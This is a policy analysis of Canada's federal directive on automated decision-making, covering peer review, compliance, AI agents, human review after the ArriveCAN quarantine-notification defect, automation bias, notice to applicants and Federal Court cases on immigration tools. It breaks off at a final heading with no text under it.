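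A department can choose experts from any level of government, a university, a civil society group such as a labour union, or a private firm. It can also ask an advisory board designated by TBS. At Level IV, the 2023 text limited government experts to those from three federal bodies: the National Research Council, Statistics Canada and the Communications Security Establishment, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security.

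Only Level IV requires independent reports from more than one expert, so one person could judge both the statistics and the ethics of a Level III system. The guide strongly recommends several reviewers at every level for this reason, but a department can comply without following that advice.

The reviewer first checks the AIA's answers against the evidence. If the AIA needs updating, the review should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. The reviewer then looks at data quality, fairness, privacy, security and whether the system is ready for use.

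Reviewers mostly examine documents. They should have access to the model "where possible", but they can assess the supporting material without reproducing the system's results. A reviewer could confirm that the department had tested for bias using a sensible method, but might miss a mistake in running the test. Reproducing everything would take a lot of work, but a few test cases chosen by the reviewer would make the check much stronger with little extra work.

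The department also has a good deal of control over the process. It selects the reviewer, may pay for the review, and produces the public summary if it does not release the full report, although it has to consult the reviewer on the wording. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest, recommends experts from outside the department, and warns about departments reviewing each other's work. But it does not give the reviewer a veto, so the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program can go ahead after considering the report.

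A department can publish a plain-language summary instead of the full report if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure, but must justify doing so. The guide only encourages departments to publish their response to the review, so readers might learn that an expert found a serious flaw but not whether the department fixed it.

The 2023 text also gave departments the option of publishing a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. TBS proposed removing this option in 2024 because a journal was unlikely to examine a system's ethics and technology as broadly as the directive intended. The current guide no longer lists it, so TBS probably went ahead. The change was sensible because a journal referee decides whether an article is worth publishing, which has little to do with whether a department should use the system on benefit applicants.

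It is unclear how many reviews departments have published. They had no duty to publish them before April 2023, an omission that Bitar and colleagues called a "missed opportunity", so the early AIAs are little evidence of how common reviews were. The deadline for existing systems passed in April 2024, and since then an AIA on the portal at Level II or above should normally be accompanied by a review or a summary. This is one of the few duties in the directive that outsiders can check without requesting information from the government.

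### Sanctions and the signed summary

The Treasury Board's Framework for the Management of Compliance sets out the possible consequences for departments and officials that break the board's rules. These range in severity from training, education and collaboration to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. When Bitar and colleagues wrote their report for the third review, TBS had never taken disciplinary action over the directive.

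That record does not prove that TBS ignored violations. The rules were new, few systems were in scope, and training a department that has misunderstood its duties is more useful than fining someone. But an official deciding how much effort to put into an AIA in those years would have had little reason to fear a penalty.

TBS also had limited time to look for violations. The original directive required a review every six months, but the first set of amendments took more than 18 months to finalise, so the next review was due before the last one had produced a new text. Bitar and colleagues said their team was almost always working on one or even two reviews. This left less time for outreach and for helping departments interpret the rules. TBS changed the interval to two years in 2023.

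The fourth review made compliance a priority. In its 2024 proposals, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) proposed several linked changes to "increase and verify" it. Before launch, the responsible assistant deputy minister would send TBS a signed summary explaining how the system is fair, effective and transparent. The Chief Information Officer of Canada would monitor how departments applied the directive and recommend actions. TBS would publish an annual summary of departments' reports on the portal.

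The requirement for a signed summary is probably now in force. On 28 May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) page on the Algorithmic Impact Assessment also listed its Office of the Chief Information Officer as responsible for overseeing compliance, but it did not mention an annual summary. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting an American AI risk framework to Canadian rules, reports that existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply. If TBS also adopted the proposed annual summary, a full edition would therefore have been difficult to produce before the second half of 2026.

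The signed summary should help, because a senior official who must sign a claim of compliance has a reason to ask whether the bias tests took place. It also gives TBS a record to compare with the portal. If a department sends a summary but the portal has no AIA, TBS can ask why.

But the official is vouching for their own program, and the summary helps only with departments that accept that the directive applies. If a department wrongly decides that a system is out of scope, it does not complete an AIA, hire a reviewer or send TBS a summary, so the most serious failures could produce no paperwork. TBS could address this by requiring a short signed explanation whenever a department uses personal information in an automated system and concludes that the directive does not apply. Based on the register's figures, this would cover between 88 and 190 systems, minus those already assessed, which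 is manageable for a government of this size.

The directive also helps TBS and other investigators once they suspect a problem. Under the 2023 text, a department using proprietary software had to ensure that the government kept the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case. The government could also authorise outside experts to examine it. These provisions prevent a supplier from using commercial secrecy to block an inquiry, but they don't ensure that anyone starts one.

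The fourth review would also have removed one publication requirement. The 2023 text required departments to release custom source code that the government owned, with exceptions for sensitive material. TBS proposed dropping this because the government no longer required the release of any other source code. The change would be consistent with that policy, and most applicants would never read the code. But for a simple tool that sorts applications using rules that officers wrote, the code contains the rules, and a lawyer or journalist could have used it to check the department's description.

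At the same time, TBS consulted on banning some uses outright. One example was inferring people's emotions to judge their skills without human oversight. Banning this would have addressed a concern about hiring software that Bitar and colleagues raised in the third review. The list of unacceptable uses would have gone into a separate directive, the Directive on Service and Digital. A ban is clearer than an impact score because nobody has to add up points, but like the publication rules, it depends on departments disclosing their systems.

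### Digital Transformation Canada

The planned transfer of some TBS functions to Digital Transformation Canada makes it less clear who will enforce the directive. The September 2026 announcement did not settle whether oversight of the directive would be among those functions.

The Treasury Board issues the directive and decides on serious consequences for non-compliance. Under the 2023 text, the Chief Information Officer of Canada provides guidance and maintains the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). If the Chief Information Officer's staff move to the new body, the daily work of overseeing departments might well move with them, while ministers keep the power to change the rules or penalise someone.

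The transfer would have advantages, since a body with more engineers could test a system instead of relying on the department's description of it. But Digital Transformation Canada will bring together offices that run federal technology, and people whose job is to get departments using AI may be reluctant to delay a launch over a missing assessment. TBS already has a milder version of this conflict, since it both promotes and polices digital government. The government could reduce the risk by keeping compliance staff separate from those who deliver projects, and by stating before the transfer which office will receive the signed summaries.

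### What self-reporting would show of AI agents

Publishing an assessment before launch makes sense when launches are rare and obvious. If a department spends a year buying a system, somebody can reasonably take a few weeks to fill in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This approach suits AI agents less well, because an employee might set one up in an afternoon.

Departments published 22 AIAs in the four years and four months after the April 2020 deadline, or about five a year. Suppose 40 teams in one benefits department each create an agent that helps with applications, and all the agents are rated Level II. The department would need 40 AIAs, almost twice as many as the entire government had published by August 2024. It would have to complete each one twice and get at least 40 peer reviews, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months for each review. The teams would probably give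 up on most of the agents, or find reasons to believe that the directive did not apply.

Agents would be hard even to count in the register. Several departments have adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. Whether this counts as one system or five hardly matters for a chatbot that answers employees' questions, but it would matter for agents. Two teams could use the same product, one with permission only to read files and the other with permission to write to applicants and close their cases. An entry under the product's name would fit both, so readers could not tell which one could cause someone to lose a benefit.

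Some agents may not have a clear launch. Outside suppliers developed 38 per cent of the systems on the register, and Microsoft alone accounts for 46 systems. If a supplier adds an agent to office software that a department has used for years, employees could try it on real files before anyone in charge of the program has heard of it. The department would have no project to write an AIA for, although it could still be required to complete one.

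The published record would also go out of date faster for an agent. Whenever a department gives an agent a new permission, the public description is wrong until the department updates the AIA. Such changes could happen every few weeks, compared with perhaps every year or two for a conventional system.

Departments could assess agents in groups, completing one AIA for all the agents that support the same decision, use the same data and have the same permissions. A peer reviewer could then test a sample from each group. This would cut 40 assessments to perhaps three or four. Departments would be tempted to define the groups too broadly, so the AIA should list the exact permissions, and an agent that gains a new permission should leave the group until the department has assessed it.

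The inventory should not depend on people remembering to fill in a form. An agent needs access, such as an account, before it can change a record or send an email, so a department could compile its list of agents from its access records and update it daily. The public version could leave out details that would help an attacker. Departments would still need AIAs to assess whether an agent treats applicants fairly, but the list would include agents that a department had wrongly judged to be out of scope and for which TBS would never have received a signed summary.

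## Human review, and how ArriveCAN got round it

To prevent errors such as an agent sending an applicant the wrong letter, the directive relies mainly on officials who check a system's work before it takes effect. A complete list of agents would not prevent these errors.

A system at Level I or II may decide alone, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. For Levels III and IV, the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also requires "specific human intervention points" earlier in the process, where a person must approve or correct something before the process continues. The text does not specify how many points a process needs, where they belong or what the reviewer must look at.

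The Government of Canada's November 2024 proposal would settle some of this. Officials would have to review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness at Levels III and IV, and would take part in quality assurance at the two lower levels. Departments would also have to record each time an official overrode a system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's October 2025 page on the assessment tool still lists the extent of human involvement among the duties that grow with the impact level, so the basic design remained in place after the review.

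Neither version covers what happens after the official decides. This gap hardly matters when the officer who decides also posts the letter, but much more when software sends it, as it did to about 10,200 travellers in the summer of 2022.

### How the error got past the border officers

ArriveCAN was the app and website that travellers used during the COVID-19 pandemic to give the government their vaccination and travel details. Fully vaccinated travellers did not have to quarantine, but most others had to quarantine for 14 days. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) traces how the app gave vaccinated people the wrong instructions.

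For each traveller, ArriveCAN was supposed to work out whether they were exempt from quarantine and store the answer in a field called "quarantine_exempted", which defaulted to "false". In version 3.0, if someone using an Apple device selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and came back later to finish it, the app never did the calculation. The field stayed at "false", and the app treated a vaccinated traveller as someone who had to quarantine.

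These travellers then met a Canada Border Services Agency officer, who should have been the safeguard. But the officers used a separate program, the Contact Trace Desktop App, which did not show ArriveCAN's field. The desktop app made its own assessment and correctly showed the travellers as exempt, so the officers let them in without telling them to quarantine. ArriveCAN's field would have changed only if an officer had changed something in the desktop app, and the officers had no reason to do that because everything on their screen was correct.

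ArriveCAN then acted on the value it had set, sending the travellers notifications and emails that told them to quarantine and report on their health or risk fines of up to $5,000. It also passed the value to the Public Health Agency of Canada, whose staff could phone people who did not respond. Those callers would have believed the travellers had to quarantine.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
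| October 2021 | The health agency completes and publishes an AIA for ArriveCAN |
| By 27 April 2022 | ArriveCAN's contact page offers a form for vaccinated travellers wrongly told to quarantine |
| 28 June 2022 | The border agency releases version 3.0 |
| 14 July 2022 | The border agency identifies the defect |
| 20 July 2022 | The border agency releases a fix |
| 26 July 2022 | The health agency emails affected travellers to say they can ignore the messages |
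| 21 February 2023 | The border agency tells the Commissioner that it will not correct its records |
| 29 May 2023 | The Commissioner's findings are dated |
| 30 May 2023 | The border agency reports that it has corrected the records |

It took 16 days to find the defect and 28 to tell everyone affected. The advice given to callers may have caused part of the delay. Since May, before the faulty version existed, support staff had been telling vaccinated travellers who complained about these messages to ignore them and explain themselves when an enforcement officer called. This was reasonable advice for one caller, but it let staff deal with each complaint without asking why there were so many. The Commissioner thought the complaints should have led to a solution within days.

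The border agency had run more than 1,800 test cases and more than 2,700 regression tests, which check that existing features still work after a change, before releasing version 3.0. None of them exposed the defect. The agency argued that nobody can find every error in advance. The Commissioner agreed, but saw no evidence that saving a form and returning to it was unusual. The Commissioner expected the agency to identify the wrong results that could hurt people most and test thoroughly for their possible causes. The agency later added 100 regression tests for the save feature.

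### The officer who kept the rating at Level II

The 2021 assessment covered a narrower issue than the one that caused the trouble. According to the Government of Canada's record, it concerned software that scanned travellers' proof of vaccination and turned the image into text. The health agency reasoned that if the software could not read a certificate, a border officer would inspect it by hand, so any effect on the traveller would be brief and reversible. This reasoning contributed to the Level II rating.

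This is somewhat circular, because the agency counted on an officer's check when it described the impact as moderate, and the directive does not require an officer's check at the resulting level. The government could have removed the officers and still met the human review rule, at least until it updated the assessment.

Even a higher rating might not have helped. At Level III, a human would have had to make the final decision, and arguably one already did, since an officer had looked at each affected traveller's file and correctly concluded that the person was exempt. But the rule does not require the software to act on the human's decision.

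### What the Commissioner would require

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada set out a stricter standard for systems that rely on people to make the final decision when the result could harm someone:

- an identifiable person takes a "positive action", such as selecting an option or signing a form, that shows what they decided;
- the department keeps a record of the information that person relied on;
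- that action, and nothing else, triggers the consequences, so the software's suggestion can never take effect by default.

ArriveCAN most clearly failed the last condition. Its default was the harmful outcome, a quarantine order, which took effect unless somebody intervened. Under the Commissioner's standard, a missing calculation would not have led to a quarantine order, because an officer would have had to choose to issue one.

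Other regulators have asked for parts of this. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), a worldwide body of privacy regulators, recalled its earlier call for a recorded and genuine human review of employment decisions. In its audit guidance, *Human review*, the UK's ICO expects organisations to log what reviewers considered as well as what they decided. The Commissioner also ties the record to the software's power to act, which makes it much more useful for agents.

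The border agency rejected the finding that it had not taken all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, as the Privacy Act requires. It argued that it had collected the information for the health agency's use, not its own. The Commissioner replied that the app was under the border agency's control and had used the field to "decide" to send the messages and notify the health agency. The border agency also said it had been under pressure, with 177 releases in two and a half years as the emergency rules kept changing. The Commissioner accepted that an emergency justifies some latitude at first, but said this no longer applied more than two years after the app's launch. He added that no urgent change in the rules seemed to have caused this defect.

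The agency had a somewhat better case for not correcting the records. The border measures had ended, it no longer used the data, the records would be deleted automatically after two years, and the travellers already knew about the mistake. The Commissioner worried that the health agency or others might still use the wrong values for fines, prosecutions or studies of trends. That risk may have been small, but the correction cannot have been very difficult, since the agency reported having made it on the day the Commissioner's special report reached Parliament.

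The agency's objection about testing supports the Commissioner's standard. If 4,500 tests cannot catch every error, a department should assume that some errors will reach real people, and should have a person check for them before they cause harm. This would not have required an extra click for every traveller, because the standard covers only adverse results and the process already sent anyone who appeared to need quarantine to an officer.

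### A chain of automated actions without an AI agent

ArriveCAN is good evidence about agents, even though it ran fixed code and did no planning, because it failed through a sequence of automated actions that bypassed a human decision. The software produced a result, a person reached a different conclusion on another screen, and the software then acted on its original result and sent it to a second organisation.

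The benefits agent described earlier could fail in the same way. Suppose it stores a recommendation to refuse an application, and an officer then approves the application in the department's case system. If the agent writes its letters from the stored recommendation, the applicant receives a refusal and the file closes. The department could still truthfully report that a human made the final decision. The Australian Government's standard for agents warns that a lack of clear decision points and approvals increases the risk of cascading errors. ArriveCAN suggests that a decision point also has to be connected to the actions that follow it.

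The comparison probably understates the problem in one respect. Fixed code tends to fail the same way under the same conditions, so the border agency could correct ArriveCAN's fault with one update and the government could write to everyone affected. An agent might send a wrong letter to one applicant and a correct one to the next, even if their files are nearly identical. But an agent with access to both records might detect a conflict between the letter and the officer's decision, which ArriveCAN could not do. A department would still be unwise to depend on that when it could block the letter until the officer approves it.

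The findings also matter for accidental actions, which the directive may not cover because no authorised official decided anything. The Commissioner treated ArriveCAN's messages as decisions that directly affected travellers, even though the border agency never intended them. The Privacy Act's accuracy duty covers personal information used "in a decision making process that directly affects that individual", including information generated by software. If an agent closed a benefit file because of a wrong value, the department could breach that duty even if the closure did not count as an administrative decision under the directive.

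### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

The border officers could not have caught the error, because they never saw it. Better connections between systems would let officers see such errors, but a reviewer who sees a wrong recommendation may still accept it. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, collected much of the evidence on human review in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The report describes three particularly relevant experiments.

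In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists each assessed mammograms from a set of 50, with suggested ratings that they were told came from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were affected too. In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians read descriptions of patients and chose an antidepressant. Some saw a recommendation from a machine-learning system, with or without an explanation. Clinicians chose worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand.

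In the third experiment, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that design, and others received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not those interests were explicit.

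None of these people were benefits officers, and the experiments do not show that human review is useless. The first two measured what happens when the advice is wrong. If a system is usually right, its advice could improve a reviewer's results overall while making the reviewer worse at catching its mistakes. But the second effect is what matters to a department that keeps officers in the process specifically to catch mistakes. The antidepressant study is also a warning about the short, readable reasons that a language model can attach to any recommendation.

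Evidence from government is less controlled but supports the same conclusion. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That figure alone cannot show whether the officers were careless, since they should agree with an accurate system most of the time. An auditor would also need to know how often they agreed when the system was wrong.

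A clearer example comes from Poland, where employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared questions from their superiors. The 2023 directive would have required training at Level III, but requiring a human to make the final decision does little when managers don't want advisers to change the algorithm's result.

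Several measures seem to help. The EDPS cites research in which showing people a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. It also suggests having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's recommendation, as some radiologists already do. One study found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right, but another found that explanations can increase it. A second reviewer can help, particularly if neither reviewer knows the other's decision. Most of these measures take time, so a department that bought an agent to save time may be reluctant to adopt them.

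### What 1,200 approvals a day would take

Suppose the benefits agent handles 400 files a day and takes all three of its state-changing actions on each: requesting a document, routing the file and issuing the result. An officer who had to approve every action would face 1,200 approvals a day. At 30 seconds each, these would take ten staff hours.

Ten hours of review a day is feasible, since it is less than the work of two full-time officers. But 30 seconds is too short for an officer to read a one-page letter carefully, let alone open the file to check whether the letter is right. Allowing five minutes for each action would take 100 hours a day, or more than 13 officers working seven and a half hours each. The department might then gain little from using the agent.

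Errors would also be rare enough to make reviewers less attentive. The defect affected half a per cent of ArriveCAN submissions. If the agent made errors at the same rate, six of its 1,200 daily actions would be wrong, and an officer would review about 199 correct actions for every wrong one. The EDPS notes that attention declines over time when failures are this rare.

European regulators have started to consider workload when judging whether human review is genuine. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the Dutch guidance requires manageable workloads and real authority to override a system. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum quota for each shift and having no other tasks while reviewing. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*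 (2025) quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". Canada's 2023 directive had no test for whether a reviewer had made a real decision or just clicked to approve, so 1,200 approvals at 30 seconds each could have satisfied it.

In its guide to agents, TBS advises a confirmation step for most state-changing actions, but it also asks departments to plan how they will staff that oversight and manage reviewers' fatigue. The table compares ways of using the same officers' time. It assumes that 80 of the 400 files are either refused or closed because the applicant did not send a document.

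| Approach | Actions checked each day | Time for each | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything quickly | 1,200 | 30 seconds | 10 |
| Approve everything carefully | 1,200 | 5 minutes | 100 |
| Check a random 10 per cent | 120 | 5 minutes | 10 |
| Check all 80 refusals and closures, plus 40 other actions at random | 120 | 5 minutes | 10 |

### Sampling, batching and reviewing by risk

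Sampling gives the officer time to check each sampled action properly. If the system takes six wrong actions a day, a random 10 per cent sample has about a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of them in a day, and about a 96 per cent chance over five days. If the officer recognises the errors in the sample, the department will probably learn of a recurring fault within a week.

That would have been a great improvement on ArriveCAN. The border agency argued, and the Commissioner accepted, that passive monitoring was unlikely to reveal an error affecting only 0.5 per cent of submissions. That may be true of someone watching daily totals, but a random sample of 1,000 submissions would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one affected traveller, and anyone who compared ArriveCAN's field with the officers' program would have seen that the two disagreed. Software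 could have made the same comparison for every traveller. A department that uses an agent should routinely check that each letter matches the officer's decision, because the check requires no judgment and software can do it for every letter.

Sampling is much less useful to the individual applicant. In those five days, the agent would have taken about 30 wrong actions, and the sample would have caught around three of them. The rest would already have affected someone, or soon would. The EDPS makes the same point about after-the-fact review and adds that a sample can miss errors concentrated in a small group. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

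The federal government already uses sampling in a case where it makes sense. For a Level I employment insurance system, employees spot-check random claims where the department expects no change in benefits, according to the Government of Canada's published assessment. Officers also recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. Nobody would otherwise look at these claims, so random checks are a low-effort way to find out whether the system is overlooking people.

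Batching would let an officer approve similar actions together, such as 50 requests for a birth certificate based on the same template. This can help the officer catch a repeated mistake. An officer who sees all 50 requests on one screen may notice that the regulation does not require a birth certificate, which would be less obvious from one request at a time. Batching is a poor way to catch mistakes about one person, such as a request based on the wrong Tremblay's record. Approving 50 requests with a single click is also hard to reconcile with the Commissioner's standard, because the officer has taken a positive action but probably has not relied on information about most of the people affected. Batching is therefore reasonable for routine requests but hard to justify for refusals.

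A third possibility is to concentrate human review on the actions that could do the most harm. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* argues that approving hundreds of low-risk recommendations soon becomes routine, while the presence of a human makes everyone think the risk is under control. In the last row of the table, an officer spends five minutes on every refusal and every closure for a missing document. The agent can send document requests without approval, because an applicant who never received one would not lose the benefit until an officer had looked at the file. That leaves three hours and 20 minutes for random checks of everything else.

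This approach depends on who decides what is risky. If the agent refers only the cases it finds doubtful, it will not refer those in which it is confidently wrong. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand unusual cases to a person, since a system may not recognise that a case is unusual. It is safer to base referral on the type of action, so that a refusal always needs an officer, however certain the agent is. The choice of cases can also be unfair. In guidance on recruitment, the ICO insists on human involvement for every candidate, "not just those who score highly". A benefits department that had officers check only approvals, to protect public money, would make a similar mistake.

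For the benefits agent, the best use of ten hours is the option in the last row of the table, together with an automatic comparison of letters and decisions. But the directive would allow this only at Level I or II. At Level III, an officer would have to make the final decision on all 400 files, including the 320 approvals. At five minutes each, that would take more than 33 hours, which is the work of between four and five full-time officers. The extra cost may be justified where a wrong approval could also hurt someone, for instance by leaving an applicant with a debt to repay. The cost also gives a department a strong reason to want a Level II score.

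Whichever approach a department chooses, it should test whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Airports do this by inserting fictional images of weapons into X-ray scans and telling screeners at once whether they spotted them. The EDPS checklist recommends similar tests where they would not affect real people or make the reviewers' work worse. A department could add five invented files, each with a known error, to the officers' queue every day, which would give it 100 results after 20 working days. If the officers caught only 60 of the errors, the department would have good reason to give them more time or stop the agent from issuing refusals. If they also often overrode the agent on real files, hiring more reviewers would be the wrong response. The checklist treats a frequent need for intervention as a sign of a design fault, and advises against putting such a system into production until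 the fault is fixed.

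## Notice, explanation and recourse for the people affected

Officers will miss some of an agent's mistakes, and the applicant is often best placed to notice them. She may know, for example, that she owes the government nothing or that she has already sent her birth certificate. But she can correct a mistake only if she knows what the department did and whom to tell. The directive therefore requires departments to give notice before a decision, explain the decision afterwards, and tell people how to challenge it.

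### What the department has to tell people

The Government of Canada's November 2024 proposal is the best guide to the June 2025 wording of these duties. TBS appears to have adopted much of it, though details may have changed.

Under the proposal, a department posts a plain-language notice wherever it deals with clients, whether online, in person, by mail or by phone. At every level, the notice tells them that an automated system will make or assist the decision. At Levels III and IV, the proposed notice must also direct clients to a general explanation of the system, which the department publishes at every level. This explanation covers:

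- the system's role in the decision;
- the data it uses, and how the department collected that data;
- the criteria it applies;
- its output, and how to interpret it;
- the main factors behind a decision;
- the results of any reviews or audits.

From Level II up, a client also gets an individual explanation if the department refuses a benefit or service or takes regulatory action. The explanation must give the reason for the decision, the main factors that led to the system's output, and how officers used that output. At Level I, a refused client gets only the general explanation, unless another law entitles her to more. A client whose file is waiting in a queue gets no individual explanation at any level, because the department hasn't refused her anything.

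The proposal also strengthens the duty to provide recourse. The earlier text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required departments to provide "any applicable recourse options", so a department could comply by pointing to whatever appeal existed, however slow. The new wording requires options to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". This is a much better standard, although the official responsible for a benefit program may have little control over how quickly an outside tribunal hears appeals.

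Finally, departments would have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use these records to find and correct problems. ArriveCAN's support staff, who dealt with similar complaints one at a time, would have had a clear duty to look for a common cause.

### What an immigration applicant can find out

IRCC's triage tool for International Experience Canada, a program that lets young people from abroad work in Canada, is a good test of these duties. IRCC published an AIA for the tool and an analysis of how its effects might vary by gender, age and other characteristics. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who wrote *Fair process*, told Kaye in March 2024 that he was surprised to see the analysis. He called its publication "unheard of in terms of public disclosure". He and other lawyers had requested such analyses before, with little success.

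Tao and his colleagues learned from this disclosure that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. A lawyer can use this to check that a client's travel history is complete before the client applies, or to look for signs of bias if IRCC refuses the application. Kaye describes IRCC's assessments as the main public source of information about these systems. Tao had criticised the assessment process, but he welcomed the disclosure and hoped for more.

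An applicant cannot learn from a general document which category she was in or which factor put her there. In *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, Prehar uses a chart that a lawyer obtained through an access-to-information request to describe an IRCC triage tool that sorts applications into low, medium and high complexity. The tool apparently approves the eligibility of low-complexity applicants automatically and sends the rest to officers. Prehar could not determine how it chose between the categories. Two applicants with similar jobs and savings could therefore get different levels of scrutiny without either knowing.

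IRCC's concern about fraud may justify keeping some rules secret, but telling a refused applicant which category she was in would reveal much less than publishing the rules. The proposed wording might require IRCC to tell her, because the explanation must cover how officers used the system's output. IRCC could reply that the officer assessed the application afresh and never used the category. TBS could settle this by stating that sending a file for closer scrutiny counts as using the output.

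Notice can also be accurate and still leave the applicant with an explanation that makes no sense. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that IRCC refused Dr. Adé, a biomedical researcher, after attributing job duties to her that she had never performed or described. The refusal letter disclosed that IRCC had used generative AI in the review and stated that an officer had verified all the generated content. Her lawyer asked how anyone could have read the description and believed it matched his client. The disclosure does not prove that the AI invented the duties, since an officer could have copied them from another file. But it gave the lawyer something specific to ask about, which most applicants don't have.

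Bonisteel, a lawyer, told the radio station CJME that five years earlier refusals had shown some sign that an officer had considered the evidence, but that most now contained "canned lines". She blamed automation and the pressure on officers to work quickly. Her account doesn't show how much each contributed, and standard sentences are much older than AI. Still, it suggests that a department could send all refused applicants an explanation without telling them much about their own cases.

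### How the Federal Court has treated automated tools

An applicant who thinks software contributed to a bad refusal can ask the Federal Court for judicial review. The court considers whether the process was fair and whether the decision was reasonable, which under the Supreme Court's 2019 *Vavilov* ruling means justified, transparent and intelligible. It does not decide the application itself, so an applicant who wins normally gets a new decision from another officer, who may refuse her again.

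Most of the relevant cases concern Chinook, the processing tool whose place under the directive is disputed.

| Case | Complaint | What the court held |
|---|---|---|
| *Haghshenas* (2023) | AI had produced a work permit refusal | An officer made the decision, so the use of AI was irrelevant |
| *Raja* (2023) | Chinook left too little time for a proper assessment | The applicant had no evidence that the tool affected his case |
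| *Safarian* (2023) | The officer relied on standard sentences | Standard wording is allowed, but these reasons were illogical |
| *Khosravi* (2023) | The reasons did not address the applicant's study plan | The officer had not properly considered the plan |
| *Mehrara* (2024) | Chinook limited the officer's discretion, and IRCC disclosed too little about it | The refusal was unreasonable, but the arguments about Chinook failed |

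Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, still treats *Haghshenas* as the leading authority. The court held there that the validity of a decision depends on whether it is reasonable, and that "to hold otherwise would elevate process over substance". But according to Prehar, nobody had briefed the court on how the Chinook software worked, and the government had not rebutted the applicant's claims about it.

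Some commentators have read too much into the ruling. The court relied on evidence that an officer had made the decision, but BC Injury Law's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions* presents the ruling as permission for AI to write decisions. The court also called the use of AI irrelevant, which fits poorly with HR Insider's suggestion that fairness depends on whether the software is AI. That would also be a bad test, because a simple spreadsheet can keep an officer from seeing an important document as easily as a language model can. Karas and Asadi read the case more narrowly, arguing that a general objection to the tool will fail, but that an applicant who can connect the tool to a specific error may succeed.

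In *Khosravi*, the court said that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision of the application". The court did not know whether Chinook had caused the problem in that case, but it did not need to, because the applicant could show that the officer's reasons did not match her study plan.

*Mehrara* shows how hard it is to obtain the records behind a decision. IRCC had refused a study permit to a self-employed workshop manager from Iran because the officer saw no logical progression in her studies and career. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not dealt with detailed evidence on that point. But the applicants also wanted Chinook's working notes, its risk indicators and the spreadsheet used in the decision. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the judge held that IRCC did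 not have to produce any of them. The notes were evidence of the officer's thoughts, which matter little to a court assessing her reasons, and the spreadsheet mostly rearranged information that IRCC held elsewhere.

The request for risk indicators was stronger. The applicants had evidence that a separate tool searched IRCC's data for trends, and the judge accepted that problematic categories from that tool could introduce bias if they reached Chinook. But there was evidence that a firewall and a process for removing bias stood between the two tools, and IRCC's records contained no indicator for this application. The judge still warned the government that systematically deleting material generated by Chinook was not best practice and could cause it trouble in a later case.

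Under these rulings, applicants have to prove that a tool affected their case while the department holds most of the evidence. Karas calls this a "black box" problem. Administrative Law Matters concludes that people who want to learn how departments use technology should look to access-to-information requests and changes to the law instead of the courts. That seems right for most applicants, who will do better by challenging the reasons they were given.

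### Whether a breach of the directive helps in court

Karas and Asadi's July 2026 survey of these cases describes none in which a breach of the directive decided the outcome. A litigant who relied on such a breach would start at a disadvantage because the directive is not a statute.

An applicant's best argument would probably be legitimate expectations, a doctrine under which Canadian courts can hold the government to a clear public promise about procedure. A published commitment to explain every refusal at Level II or above looks like such a promise. A missing AIA would be harder to use because, judging by *Raja*, a court would ask how its absence affected her, and she would rarely be able to say. The breach could still help her indirectly. If the department never published an explanation of its system, her lawyer could argue that the department should not benefit from her lack of evidence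 about it.

### When an agent's client should get notice

Notice is simple for the benefits agent described earlier. The department knows the agent will help with every application, so it can give notice in a sentence on the application form.

Notice is harder to give when an agent chooses its own steps. A benefit recipient might write only to ask about a payment date, and the agent might refer her to investigators. The department could not have notified her beforehand, because it did not expect the agent to make that decision.

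The only workable time to give notice is therefore when the agent gains the ability to act on people's accounts. The notice should list the actions that could hurt someone, such as setting a deadline, holding a payment or referring a person for investigation. A vague statement like "We may use automated systems" would satisfy almost nobody. Because the list would be general, it would also not warn a particular suspect that investigators were about to look at her file. But the notice would be of little use if the department could not say what the agent was able to do, which is another reason not to launch an agent whose abilities the department cannot describe.

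People also need notice when the agent's action requires them to respond. If it asks an applicant for a bank statement, the message should give the deadline, the consequence of missing it, and a way to reach an employee. The agent should send the message through a channel the applicant uses, since someone who applied on paper may not check the email address on an old form. The proposed wording covers notice that automation is involved but does not clearly extend to these details, which matter more to the applicant than knowing that software wrote the message.

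### Whether a log explains the outcome

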